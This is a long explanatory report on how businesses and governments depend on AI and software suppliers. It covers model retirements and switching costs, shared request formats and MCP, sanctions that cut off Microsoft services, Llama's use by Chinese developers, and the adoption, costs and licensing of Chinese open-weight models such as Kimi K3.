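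Developers can reduce the problem by requesting a dated version, which the supplier is supposed to keep unchanged, but this has sometimes failed. In May 2025 Google redirected requests for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro dated 25 March to a newer version, and developers complained that the date in the name had implied a fixed model.

### What a business has to redo

A business that builds on a model accumulates work that fits that model, and much of it needs checking or repeating after a change.

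| What the business has built | Move to the supplier's next model | Move to a rival's model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts (written instructions) | Test and adjust | Adjust more, or rewrite |
| Tests | Run again | Run again, after moving any the supplier hosts |
| Tool connections | Check for changed names and settings | Convert to the rival's format |
| Fine-tuned version | Train again, if the supplier still allows it | Train again from the original examples |
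| Document search index | Rebuild if the indexing model changes | Usually rebuild |
| Stored user memory | Usually stays | Export or rebuild |
| Security approval | Often a short review | New contract and full review |

A fine-tuned model is especially hard to keep because the supplier holds its weights. The customer keeps the training examples, but OpenAI shuts down each fine-tuned version along with the model it is based on. OpenAI will also stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs from its remaining self-service customers on 6 January 2027. Google, however, opened fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash to all its cloud customers in November, according to Google Cloud. A business that relies on fine-tuning may have to change suppliers to continue.

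Providers can also retire the tools that customers use to manage a change. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave 30 November 2026 as the closing date for the company's hosted testing service and its store of reusable prompts, and directed customers to move the prompts into their own code. Replacing the embedding model behind a search index creates a different problem. The model turns each document into a list of numbers so that a computer can find documents with similar meanings. Numbers from two embedding models usually can't be compared, so the business has to process its whole collection again after a change.

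Personal memory is easier to move when it consists of readable notes. In early 2026 Anthropic introduced a way to import it into Claude. The user asks the old chatbot to write out what it remembers, then pastes the answer into Claude. That answer may be incomplete.

A newer model that a supplier recommends as a replacement can do worse at a given task than the old one. In *Please don't discontinue Gemini 2.5 Flash* (2026), a thread on Google's developer forum, one customer reported that Gemini 3 Flash did worse in internal tests even after changes to the prompts. Another reported the same problem with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Google eventually sent their requests to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which came out after they wrote, so their tests did not cover that model.

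Surveys suggest that businesses often change models but seldom change suppliers. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, surveyed about 150 technical leaders in 2025 and found that 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier in the previous year, 23% had not changed, and 11% had changed supplier. In early 2026 another investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, reported that 81% of the 100 large companies in its survey used or were testing models from three or more families. The two findings are compatible because a company can add a second supplier for new work while leaving its existing programs with the first.

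Businesses rarely publish how much work it takes to change models. One executive told Andreessen Horowitz in 2025 that prompts for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, were many pages long and tuned for OpenAI's models, and that changing models could now take a lot of engineering time. *Gemini model lifecycle is incompatible with production workloads, reconsidering provider choice* (2026), a customer's post on Google's forum, lists the steps for replacing a model: testing the replacement on real traffic, trying it in a copy of the system, getting approval, deploying it and monitoring the result. The customer considered two weeks far too short for this, but found it expensive to leave Google, which also supplied the company's search, voice and image models.

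Suppose moving to the supplier's next model takes 45 days of engineering work and moving to a rival's takes 60. Two engineers would need about four and a half weeks for the first move, which fits within Anthropic's 60 days but not within the 29 days that Gemini 2.5 Pro's users had. At $800 a day, the first move costs $36,000 and the second $48,000. While the old model is available, a rival has to offer savings of more than $48,000 to win the customer. Once the supplier retires it, the customer has to spend at least $36,000 anyway, so the rival needs to offer only $12,000 more than the successor does. Frequent retirements therefore make a supplier's models more expensive to use but its customers easier for rivals to win.

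### Shared request formats and routers

Many suppliers accept requests in Chat Completions, a format that OpenAI designed for its own API. A program using this format sends the name of a model and a list of messages, each labelled with who wrote it. The developer can often try a rival's model by changing the web address, the access key and the model's name. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, Google offers its Gemini 4 models through Chat Completions and also hosts Meta's Muse models through Responses, OpenAI's newer format.

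The shared format covers only what the suppliers have in common. They differ, for example, in how they handle temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's answers are. Google Cloud warned in July 2026 that Gemini 3.6 Flash would ignore it, and Anthropic's newest API version rejects any request that includes it. A program can therefore connect and still behave differently, or fail because of one unsupported setting.

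No standards body governs the format either. OpenAI decides what its own API accepts, and rivals choose how closely to follow. In August 2026 OpenAI shut down another interface, the Assistants API, after a year's notice. That interface stored conversations on OpenAI's servers, so its users had conversations to move as well as requests to rewrite.

A routing service reduces the work further. OpenRouter, for example, gives a developer one account and one request format for hundreds of models, and can send a request to a second host if the first fails. The developer then depends on the router's prices, its reliability and its access to each model. A company can run routing software itself instead, but that also carries risks. In March 2026 attackers published two versions of LiteLLM, a popular open-source router, with code that stole passwords and access keys. With either kind of router, the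 developer still has to test the second model before an emergency, because the router cannot make its answers match the first model's.

### A tool call through the Model Context Protocol

A business that wants an AI model to look up invoices or book meetings has to connect it to other software. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for such connections, in November 2024. A company with five AI applications and 20 tools might otherwise need 100 separate connections. With MCP, each application and tool needs to support the protocol once, for a total of 25 implementations.

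Suppose an employee asks an assistant which of a customer's invoices are overdue. The request goes through these steps:

1. The assistant app connects to the accounting program's MCP server, a program that accepts requests in the MCP format, and sends the command `tools/list`.
2. The server returns its tools. One is `find_invoices`, with a description in English and two inputs, `customer` and `status`.
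3. The app sends the employee's question to the AI model together with this list, which it converts into the format the model's API expects.
4. The model cannot open the accounts itself. It returns a request to run `find_invoices` with the customer's name and the status "overdue".
5. The app checks whether the employee may see the accounts, asks for confirmation if the company requires it, and sends `tools/call` to the server.
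6. The server finds the invoices and returns them. The app passes them to the model, which writes the answer.

If the company changes models, the accounting server can stay as it is. The app has to convert the tool list for the new model in step 3, and the company has to test whether that model picks the right tool and inputs in step 4. MCP makes tools easier to reuse, but the company still needs the accounting firm to keep its server running and somebody willing to supply a model.

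OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025, although its direct competitor Anthropic had created it. In December 2025 Anthropic transferred the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that manages many open-source projects. The foundation's board controls the money, while the protocol's maintainers decide technical changes through public written proposals. At the time of the transfer, the lead maintainers were the engineers who had created MCP at Anthropic, and they could veto changes. This gives a few people more power than they would have in 3GPP, where member companies can settle a dispute by vote. But the specification and much of the software are open source, so rivals could continue with their own version if they disliked a decision.

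Companies can also create new dependence with products built on an open protocol. Google sells a gateway that checks and records MCP traffic, and a registry that lists a company's approved tools. In November, Google Cloud began testing a version that covers software running on other companies' clouds. A customer that adopts the gateway could change models freely but would have to rebuild its access rules and records if it left.

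### Nayara Energy and the International Criminal Court

Sanctions can disrupt a customer's access to hosted software. On 18 July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian state company Rosneft owns 49%. Four days later, Nayara's staff lost access to their Microsoft email and Teams accounts.

Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court, arguing that Microsoft had acted on its own reading of European sanctions, that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension, and that Microsoft was blocking data and products Nayara had paid for. Microsoft said it was discussing how to keep the service going and restored it by 30 July. Nayara then withdrew the case, so the court never ruled on whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend the service. Microsoft is American, but it also operates through European subsidiaries that must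 follow European sanctions, so its service to an Indian customer depended on European law as well.

During the stoppage, Nayara moved its email to the Indian provider Rediff. All email providers follow the same standards, so a company that owns its web domain can direct new messages to another host within hours or days. Those standards did not give Nayara access to the old messages and files on Microsoft's computers. India's government was already moving its employees' email to Zoho, an Indian company, before the stoppage, under a contract it had awarded in 2023.

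The other dispute concerns Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The United States sanctioned him in February 2025, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Many European politicians took this as proof that the US government could switch off a European institution's software.

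Microsoft disputes that version of events. It said it had been in contact with the court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection" of the sanctioned official, and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Khan evidently lost his account, but Microsoft's statement doesn't specify who disconnected it. The case is therefore good evidence that American sanctions can make an individual lose access to hosted software, but only weak evidence that Microsoft cut off a whole institution.

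The court still decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German state, as the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported in October 2025. Microsoft had tried to reassure European customers in April, before the report about Khan's email, by promising to legally challenge any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. A challenge could delay a suspension, but Microsoft would have to comply if it lost.

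Several European governments have also begun to replace American office software. France announced in January 2026 that its civil servants would switch by 2027 from Teams and Zoom to Visio, a state-built video service. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes off Microsoft's system in October 2025. It expected to spend €9 million on the wider conversion in 2026 and to save more than €15 million a year in licence fees. If those figures cover all the work, the savings would repay the spending in about seven months.

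Schleswig-Holstein's new software is mostly open source, so the state can run it on computers it controls and hire another firm to maintain it if the current one stops. In return, the state took on more of the work of testing, updating and supporting the software.

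## Meta's Llama in China: what released weights gave a rival

A developer who has downloaded a model's weights can keep using the model without the supplier's permission, just as Schleswig-Holstein can keep running its open-source software. Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, made this possible on a large scale in 2023 with its Llama models. Chinese companies, universities and military researchers used them. By 2025 Chinese developers had strong open-weight models of their own and little need for Llama. Americans still disagree about how much Meta had helped them.

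### What a release contains

Weights are useless without the model's architecture, which sets how many layers the model has and what each layer calculates. Anyone who releases weights therefore has to reveal the architecture too, along with enough code to run the model. Many releases include more. For example, when Meta released the weights of its Muse Spark model in October 2026, it also supplied fast kernels for running the model and support for training it further, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026).

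Fine-tuning costs little because the developer has already done the expensive training. One common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to add to them. The Llama model with 13 billion weights contains many tables of 5,120 by 5,120 numbers, or about 26 million each. For each table, LoRA might train two thin ones, of 5,120 by 8 and 8 by 5,120, and add their product to the original. The thin tables contain 81,920 numbers, about 0.3% as many as the original table, and are useful only in combination with it.

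Meta withheld much of what it used to make Llama 2. EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains open models, points out that Meta said almost nothing about the model's training data and did not release the code used to train it from scratch. A rival who wanted to train a similar model still had to collect trillions of words, build a system that could train on many chips at once, and hire engineers to keep it running. Those engineers would not know which of Meta's experiments had failed, and no one could turn Llama 2 into Llama 3 by studying the released weights.

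### Llama's releases and their licences

Meta announced the original model, then spelled LLaMA, on 24 February 2023 and sent the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted the files on the forum 4chan as a torrent, which lets users download files directly from one another's computers. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not delete the ones people already had. From Llama 2 onwards, Meta also let businesses use the weights, under a licence with several conditions.

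| Model | Released | Main licence terms |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February 2023 | Approved researchers only, no commercial use |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Commercial use allowed; no military use; no use to improve other language models; Meta's permission needed by companies with over 700 million monthly users |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Similar, but outputs may improve other models if their names begin with "Llama" |
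| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Similar, but no rights for developers based in the European Union |

Meta had few means of enforcing these terms. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, calls the restrictions "paper tigers". Meta would have to discover a breach, identify who was responsible, and sue them in a court that could enforce its orders against them. Llama 2's licence required users who broke it to delete the model, but Meta had to rely on them to do so. Unlike the supplier of a hosted model, Meta could not monitor how people used the weights or cut off their access.

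The terms still mattered to companies with customers, investors or a reputation to protect. They also gave the largest Chinese internet companies a reason to train their own models. Tencent's WeChat, for example, had well over 700 million users, so Tencent would have needed Meta's permission to use Llama 2.

### Yi: a copied design with new weights

The Chinese start-up 01.AI, founded by the former head of Google China, Kai-Fu Lee, released its Yi models in November 2023. The larger one had 34 billion weights. A developer with the username ehartford soon pointed out on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, that Yi had exactly Llama's architecture except for the names of two tensors (blocks of numbers). 01.AI had renamed `input_layernorm` to `ln1` and `post_attention_layernorm` to `ln2`.

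The tensor names don't affect a model's answers, but programs written for Llama look up each tensor by name, so they could not load Yi as released. Another user, chargoddard, published *Yi-34B-Llama*, a copy of Yi with Llama's names that standard Llama code could load. 01.AI apologised, saying it had renamed the tensors during experiments and forgotten to change the names back.

Some commenters accused 01.AI of trying to get around Llama's licence, which they said covered Meta's code as well as its weights. Others replied that Meta could not own an openly published architecture. A contributor to Hugging Face's software added that Meta's licence did not cover Hugging Face's code for running such models. In February 2024 the New York Times reported that 01.AI had built on Meta's technology by training its system with new data, which sounded as if the company had fine-tuned Llama.

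According to 01.AI's technical report *Yi* (2024), the company based its model's architecture on Llama's code but trained the weights from scratch on 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese that it had collected and filtered itself. The model's dimensions rule out a renamed copy of Llama's weights. Yi-34B has 60 layers that work with 7,168 numbers at a time, a width no Llama model had, and its vocabulary was twice as large as Llama's.

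EleutherAI adds that Meta had invented none of the main features that 01.AI copied. Google researchers had published two of them, and a method for tracking word order came from the Chinese company Zhuiyi Technology in 2021, so 01.AI could have assembled the same design from research papers.

Llama saved 01.AI work. In *Building the Next Generation of Open-Source and Bilingual LLMs*, the company thanks the Llama community for reducing the effort of building from scratch and for tools that work with both Llama and its own models. TechNode (2023) dates the company's founding to June 2023, and it released its first models within about five months. Llama's proven design meant fewer experiments, although a well-funded team with experienced engineers might have moved almost as fast without it.

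### ChatBIT: fine-tuning for military questions

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, described ChatBIT, a model for answering questions about military affairs from public information. The six researchers came from the Beijing Institute of Technology, Minzu University and two institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese military's main research body. They fine-tuned the weights of LLaMA-13B on about 100,000 dialogues they had collected online.

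The ChatBIT paper became widely known in November 2024 through a Reuters report, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024). Reuters described the base model as Llama 2, but LLaMA-13B belongs to the original LLaMA series, which was more than a year old when the paper appeared.

The researchers compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that American university researchers had made from the same Llama model. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU and 1.6 to 3.2 points higher on three versions of ROUGE. Both measures count how many words or phrases in an answer match a reference answer, which is only loosely related to whether the answer is right. If the reference is "The laboratory is in Maryland" and a model answers "The laboratory is in Virginia", four of the five words match.

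Cheung reports two examples from the paper. When asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT described the lab's work correctly and Vicuna got it wrong. ChatBIT also gave a fuller explanation of a Chinese measure of a weapon's contribution to combat power. But a model fine-tuned on military dialogues should beat a general chatbot at military questions, so the comparison was easy.

Pomfret and Pang also wrote that ChatBIT had beaten models roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4. That figure appears to come from Vicuna's developers, who claimed their model had about 90% of ChatGPT's quality, based on GPT-4's grading of answers to 80 general questions. It is not evidence that ChatBIT came close to GPT-4. In the published results, ChatBIT is a modest question-answering system. Reuters could not confirm its capabilities, and the researchers did not specify whether the military had put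 it into service.

Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called ChatBIT's 100,000 training dialogues "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. The comparison is a little misleading because the trillions are for training a base model, and fine-tuning needs much less. 01.AI used fewer than 10,000 dialogues to turn Yi into a chatbot. ChatBIT's makers needed so little data because Meta had already trained LLaMA-13B on a trillion tokens.

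| | Yi-34B | ChatBIT |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from Llama | Architecture and some code | The weights of LLaMA-13B |
| Added by its makers | 3.1 trillion tokens, a training system and new weights | About 100,000 dialogues and fine-tuning |
| If Meta released nothing more | 01.AI could train its next model itself | Its makers would need another developer's model to improve much |

ChatBIT therefore depended on a file that Meta had made, but this gave Meta almost no power over ChatBIT. Meta could not withdraw the file, and the researchers could switch to another base model by fine-tuning it on the same dialogues. Vicuna's developers said that fine-tuning their model on 70,000 conversations cost about $300. At that rate, fine-tuning on ChatBIT's 100,000 dialogues would cost about $430, though the new model would also need testing.

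Training the base model was much more expensive, but a military could still afford it. Meta reported that training LLaMA-13B took 135,168 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips, which would cost about $270,000 at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The data and the engineers' time would add to that.

ChatBIT was one of several such projects. Cheung describes how researchers at AVIC, a Chinese state aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar. In simulations, this raised their jamming software's score by about 25 to 31%. Police researchers in China studied using Llama to summarise incident reports.

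Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by China's military was unauthorised. It also argued that a single outdated model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI, according to Dawn's fuller version of the story, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024). Three days after the report, Meta announced that American defence agencies and contractors could use Llama for military work. Until then, its ban on military use had mainly restricted American contractors, who had good reason to obey it, and had not stopped the Chinese researchers.

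### From Llama to Qwen and DeepSeek

Many Chinese developers initially built on Llama, as Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) recount in *Beyond DeepSeek*. Llama was not an ideal base because Meta had trained it mostly on English. Its vocabulary contained fewer than a thousand Chinese characters, so the model usually had to split any other Chinese character into three pieces. The Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca project added about 20,000 Chinese entries to the vocabulary and trained the model further on Chinese text.

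Alibaba released the first open-weight version of its Qwen model in August 2023, and DeepSeek released its first language model that November. Both companies trained their own weights but acknowledged that their designs, like Yi's, largely followed Llama's. DeepSeek moved away from that design in May 2024 with its V2 model, which used 21 billion of its 236 billion weights for each token and so needed less computing. Meta did not release a Llama model of this type until April 2025.

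By January 2025, Chinese developers had good Chinese models to build on. That month, DeepSeek trained six small existing models, four versions of Qwen and two of Llama, on answers from its new R1 model. In September, Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, according to Meinhardt and colleagues.

Chinese developers could train large models before Llama existed, although this history fits the idea that Llama made them independent. In August 2022, researchers at Tsinghua University released GLM-130B, a model with 130 billion weights that they trained from scratch on English and Chinese text. Alibaba presented the first Qwen chatbot less than seven weeks after Meta announced LLaMA, too soon for Llama to have been the reason for the project.

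Chinese developers could get most of Llama's design from published research anyway, and China had many people who could use it. William Hannas of Georgetown University told Reuters that the best Chinese and American scientists collaborated too much for China to be excluded from new developments. A 2023 study by his research centre had found 370 Chinese institutions whose researchers had published papers related to general AI.

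State support also helped, although Meinhardt and colleagues do not consider it the only cause of China's success with open models. China had adopted a national AI plan in 2017, but money and planning were not enough to produce a ChatGPT there first, and in early 2023 Chinese commentators were asking why it had come from the United States.

Llama was more valuable to Chinese users with less computing power. A university laboratory that could not afford to train a base model could download Llama instead. Alibaba and DeepSeek had enough chips to train their own models, and American chip controls gave them a reason to prefer designs that needed less computing, so they moved away from Llama.

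Llama probably sped up China's independence without causing it. It gave new companies a tested design, gave small laboratories a model to practise on, and led programmers around the world to write tools that also worked with Chinese models. It probably saved China months rather than years, because other developers would soon have provided similar models. A research institute in Abu Dhabi released the weights of its Falcon models in May 2023, and the French company Mistral released its first model in September.

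01.AI could train its own base models, but by March 2025 it had stopped training very large ones and was selling services built on DeepSeek's models. It no longer depended on any American developer for its base models, but it did depend on another Chinese one.

### Did open weights help China or bind it to American technology?

After the Reuters report, Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called for new powers to "keep American AI out of China's hands". He supported the ENFORCE Act, which Congress did not pass. The bill would have let the government apply export controls to AI models and could have stopped American companies from releasing weights.

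Opponents of a ban argued that it would leave open-source AI to China. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* had already asked whether Chinese open models would replace American ones. Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* argued that the United States should want other countries to build on its models, and that China's use of an old Llama model was not a major threat. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had argued in July 2024 that closing models would not keep them from China, because spies could steal the weights.

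McCaul's side was right that Meta had given its rivals something valuable for free and could not take it back. Chinese companies used Llama's design, and Chinese military researchers used its weights. But the documented military benefits are small, and a ban at the end of 2024 would have come too late to stop Chinese developers from becoming independent. By then, Qwen and DeepSeek were already available to anyone who wanted a base for a model like ChatBIT.

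The argument for an American ecosystem was also partly right. Llama became a common standard, and 01.AI had to follow its naming so that other people's tools would work with Yi. EleutherAI counts this as a concrete benefit to Meta. But the standard tied developers to a format that anyone could copy, whereas CUDA ties them to software that Nvidia controls and updates. Because many tools built for Llama needed only small changes to work with Qwen, the standard made it easier for developers to leave Meta's models. They stayed only until Chinese models overtook Llama as the best free model. Chinese models replaced American ones in many places even though the United States never banned open weights.

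Meta itself has become more cautious. It kept Muse Spark closed for six months after the model's debut in April 2026, then released the weights of one version as Muse Spark Open (Riley 2026, *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*). That version, 1.2, dated from August. When Meta launched version 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would release the weights (Constantin 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Muse Wonder, Meta's most capable model, is also closed. Users who download Muse Spark Open therefore get a model at least one version behind Meta's hosted ones.

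Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, cites security and performance as the reasons for generally keeping the most advanced models closed. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that he nevertheless expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and welcomes this. Meta has in effect accepted part of each argument, withholding its best models while hoping to attract developers with older ones.

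Chinese developers have less reason to accept the offer than in 2023. In Meta's own tests, Muse Spark Open beat every rival listed at choosing and using software tools, but it scored 76.4 on a coding test where the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 85. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, ranks it behind the best Chinese open models overall. He also finds that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and performance, so a better American release could still win some developers back.

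The new licence also prohibits military use, and Meta still has to rely on users to obey it. Lambert expects many users to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

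## Chinese open-weight models abroad: what their adopters still depend on

Chinese open-weight models have replaced Llama as a free base for other companies' products. Cursor, an American coding start-up, used Kimi to help build its coding agent, and the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi K2.6 for simpler work, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Meta never gained much power over the Chinese developers who used Llama.

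Sharma argues that China could gain more from its free models. Users may later buy Chinese chips and cloud services, and those who want to keep up will have to return to Chinese developers for each new release. How much power this gives China depends on how widely people use the models, what it takes to run them, and how easily users can switch to another.

### How widely people use the models

Four sources measure adoption in different ways. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts downloads from Hugging Face and the derivative models published there. *State of AI, 2026* (OpenRouter, 2026) counts the tokens that OpenRouter's routing service handles. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (Ramp, 2026) tracks spending by the American businesses that use Ramp's payment cards and expense software. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) is based on a search of 21 million scientific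 papers.

| What the source counts | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face downloads up to March 2026 | 1.15 billion of Chinese models, 723 million of American, 163 million of European | Copies from other sites, and use after the download |
| OpenRouter tokens, week of 23 November 2026 | 78% went to open-weight models | Developers' own APIs, large clouds, private hardware |
| Spending on OpenRouter | Nearly three quarters went to closed models | The same |
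| American businesses that pay for AI, August 2026 | 6.4% used platforms that offer open models | Models that firms run themselves or rent from a large cloud |
| Papers that used one model family, January to June 2026 | 44.0% used an open-weight family | Use outside research |

Hugging Face counts a download each time a computer requests a model's files. A test system that fetches a small model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a bank that fetches a large model once and copies it to 1,000 servers adds one. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three quarters of the downloads and for much of the lead held by Alibaba's Qwen models. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had about as many downloads as six other developers, including OpenAI and Nvidia, had combined.

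Derivative models are better evidence, because somebody has put work into each one. Chinese models were the base for 70% of the new derivatives on Hugging Face in February 2026, up from 10% in November 2023. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen alone and describes a feedback loop in which wide use leads to improvements that attract more users. But companies don't have to publish the derivatives they use in their products, and many published ones may have hardly any users.

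Token counts from the routing service OpenRouter measure actual use. Open-weight models handled 31% of its tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% a year later. Most of this traffic goes to Chinese models. Six of the nine most used models in the week to 22 November were Chinese, and they processed 111 trillion of the service's 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). But OpenRouter's users want to compare and switch models, so they are not typical customers.

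### Why token shares and spending shares differ

Open-weight models account for most of OpenRouter's tokens but only about a quarter of its revenue because they are much cheaper. The two shares imply that closed models cost roughly ten times as much per token on average. At the prices Fortune gives, a developer who buys 900 million output tokens from DeepSeek V4 at $0.87 per million and 100 million from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at $50 per million would pay $783 for the first and $5,000 for the second. DeepSeek would supply 90% of the tokens for 14% of the bill.

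AI agents widen the difference between token use and spending. An agent sends its instructions, files and earlier results back to the model at every step, so the average agent request in October contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a person's. Most of this is repeated text, which the host can cache and charge for at a low rate. On OpenRouter, an output token costs 28 times as much as a cached input token. When developers switch an agent to a cheap model, they therefore move a very large number of tokens but relatively little spending.

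Ramp's 6.4% is a share of businesses, regardless of how much each spends. It only roughly measures open-model use because the platforms also sell closed models, and Ramp thinks the true share is probably lower. However, Ramp's method also leaves out firms that download a model or rent one from Amazon's cloud, and counting them would raise the share. The platforms' customers have mostly added open models to closed ones. In June, 96.4% of them also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), and the median customer spent $248 per employee on AI, about 23 times as much as the median business that pays for AI.

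### What scientists choose

Dunivin's study is useful because it covers people who choose a model for a particular job and report which one they used. A program searched the papers for model names. Classifiers then removed names that meant something else (most papers that mention "solar" are about energy, not the language model SOLAR), models that a paper mentioned but did not use, and statements that AI had helped write the paper. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that used a language model in the research itself.

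Dunivin separated papers that used one model family from papers that used several, because the latter often test many models to compare them. Among single-family papers, the share using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026. Qwen reached 22.0%, half of the open-weight use. Llama fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6%.

Much of the growth came from China. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimated that 37.1% of single-family papers with a lead or senior author at a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026. For papers with no apparent link to China, the figure was 9.2%, up from 0.3% in 2023. Authors at Chinese institutions were slightly less likely than other authors to use non-Chinese open-weight models, so a general preference for open models cannot explain their choices. These estimates are uncertain because Dunivin could identify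 an author's country for only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen.

Chinese models lead other open models in Hugging Face's downloads, OpenRouter's traffic and Dunivin's papers, and the papers also show use of Chinese models growing outside China. The evidence that foreign users rely on them is much weaker. Most spending on OpenRouter still goes to closed models. Few of the American businesses in Ramp's data use platforms that offer open models, and nearly all of those that do also pay OpenAI or Anthropic.

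### The capability and price gaps

Chinese models trailed American ones by four to 14 months, and by seven on average, according to an Epoch AI analysis described in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. This lag is also a fair guide to the gap between open and closed models, because nearly all the leading Chinese models were open and the leading American ones were closed.

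Comparisons from 2026 suggest a shorter lag of about three months. The testing firm Artificial Analysis rated Moonshot's Kimi K3 about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, according to Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue-sharing deals with US tech giants*. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, and Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, judged Alibaba's Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, broadly comparable to the best models of November 2025. Both comparisons leave out unreleased models.

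The gap between Kimi K3 and the leading closed models varies by task. Moonshot AI's information page for the model, *Kimi K3*, lists a score of 88.3 on a test of work in a computer terminal. Claude Fable 5, one of the two strongest closed models at the time, scored 88.0. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, K3 scored 43.5 without tools and Fable 5 scored 53.3. Moonshot ran many of these tests itself. In its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company acknowledged "a noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and the two leading closed models.

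Users who want the most capable open model also save less. K3 costs $15 per million output tokens, which is 30% of Fable 5's price. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, costs $4.40. If K3 needed twice as many tokens as Fable 5 for the same job, the saving would fall from 70% to 40%.

### Running Kimi K3

K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. A common type of AI chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user would need at least 18 of them just to hold the weights.

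The actual file is 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which raises the minimum to 20 chips. Part of the difference comes from storing a shared scale for each block of 4-bit numbers; DeepSeek's 8-bit format also uses shared scales. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, Moonshot also uses more than 4 bits per weight for some parts of the model, including those that relate each word to earlier ones.

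K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for any one token. Most of its weights are divided into 896 groups called experts, and it uses 16 of these for each token. This greatly reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, because the next token may use different experts. Each conversation in progress also takes up working memory on the chips. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips with fast links between them to serve many users efficiently, but a smaller system can also work. Dell lists K3 as compatible with a server that holds eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, which together have more than 2 terabytes of memory.

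Most users would pay less to use K3 through Moonshot than to run it themselves. Suppose a company runs K3 on 64 chips that cost $3 an hour each, or $4,608 a day in total. Moonshot charges $0.30 per million tokens of cached input, $3 for new input and $15 for output, so a coding request with 90,000 cached tokens, 10,000 new ones and 1,000 tokens of output costs 7.2 cents. The company would need more than 64,000 such requests a day to save money by running K3 itself, even without counting engineers' pay. Outlook Business reports that analysts expect few users to run K3 on their own hardware.

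Most K3 users therefore rely on a host and have no copy of the weights. They are still better placed than users of a closed model, because if their host withdraws K3 or raises its price, they can switch to another host and keep using K3. OpenRouter offered K3 from seven hosts on the day Moonshot released the weights. Users who need only a small model can do without a host. A Qwen model with 8 billion weights takes up about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight and runs on a good laptop.

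### The licence clause for hosting companies

Moonshot's licence for its K3 model limits competition between hosts. A company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 or its derivatives commercially if its total revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $20 million over any 12 months. A cloud company that earns $30 million a year therefore needs an agreement even if only $100,000 of that comes from K3. A bank with billions in revenue can run K3 for its own staff without one, as long as neither it nor an affiliate sells access to models. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is already above it.

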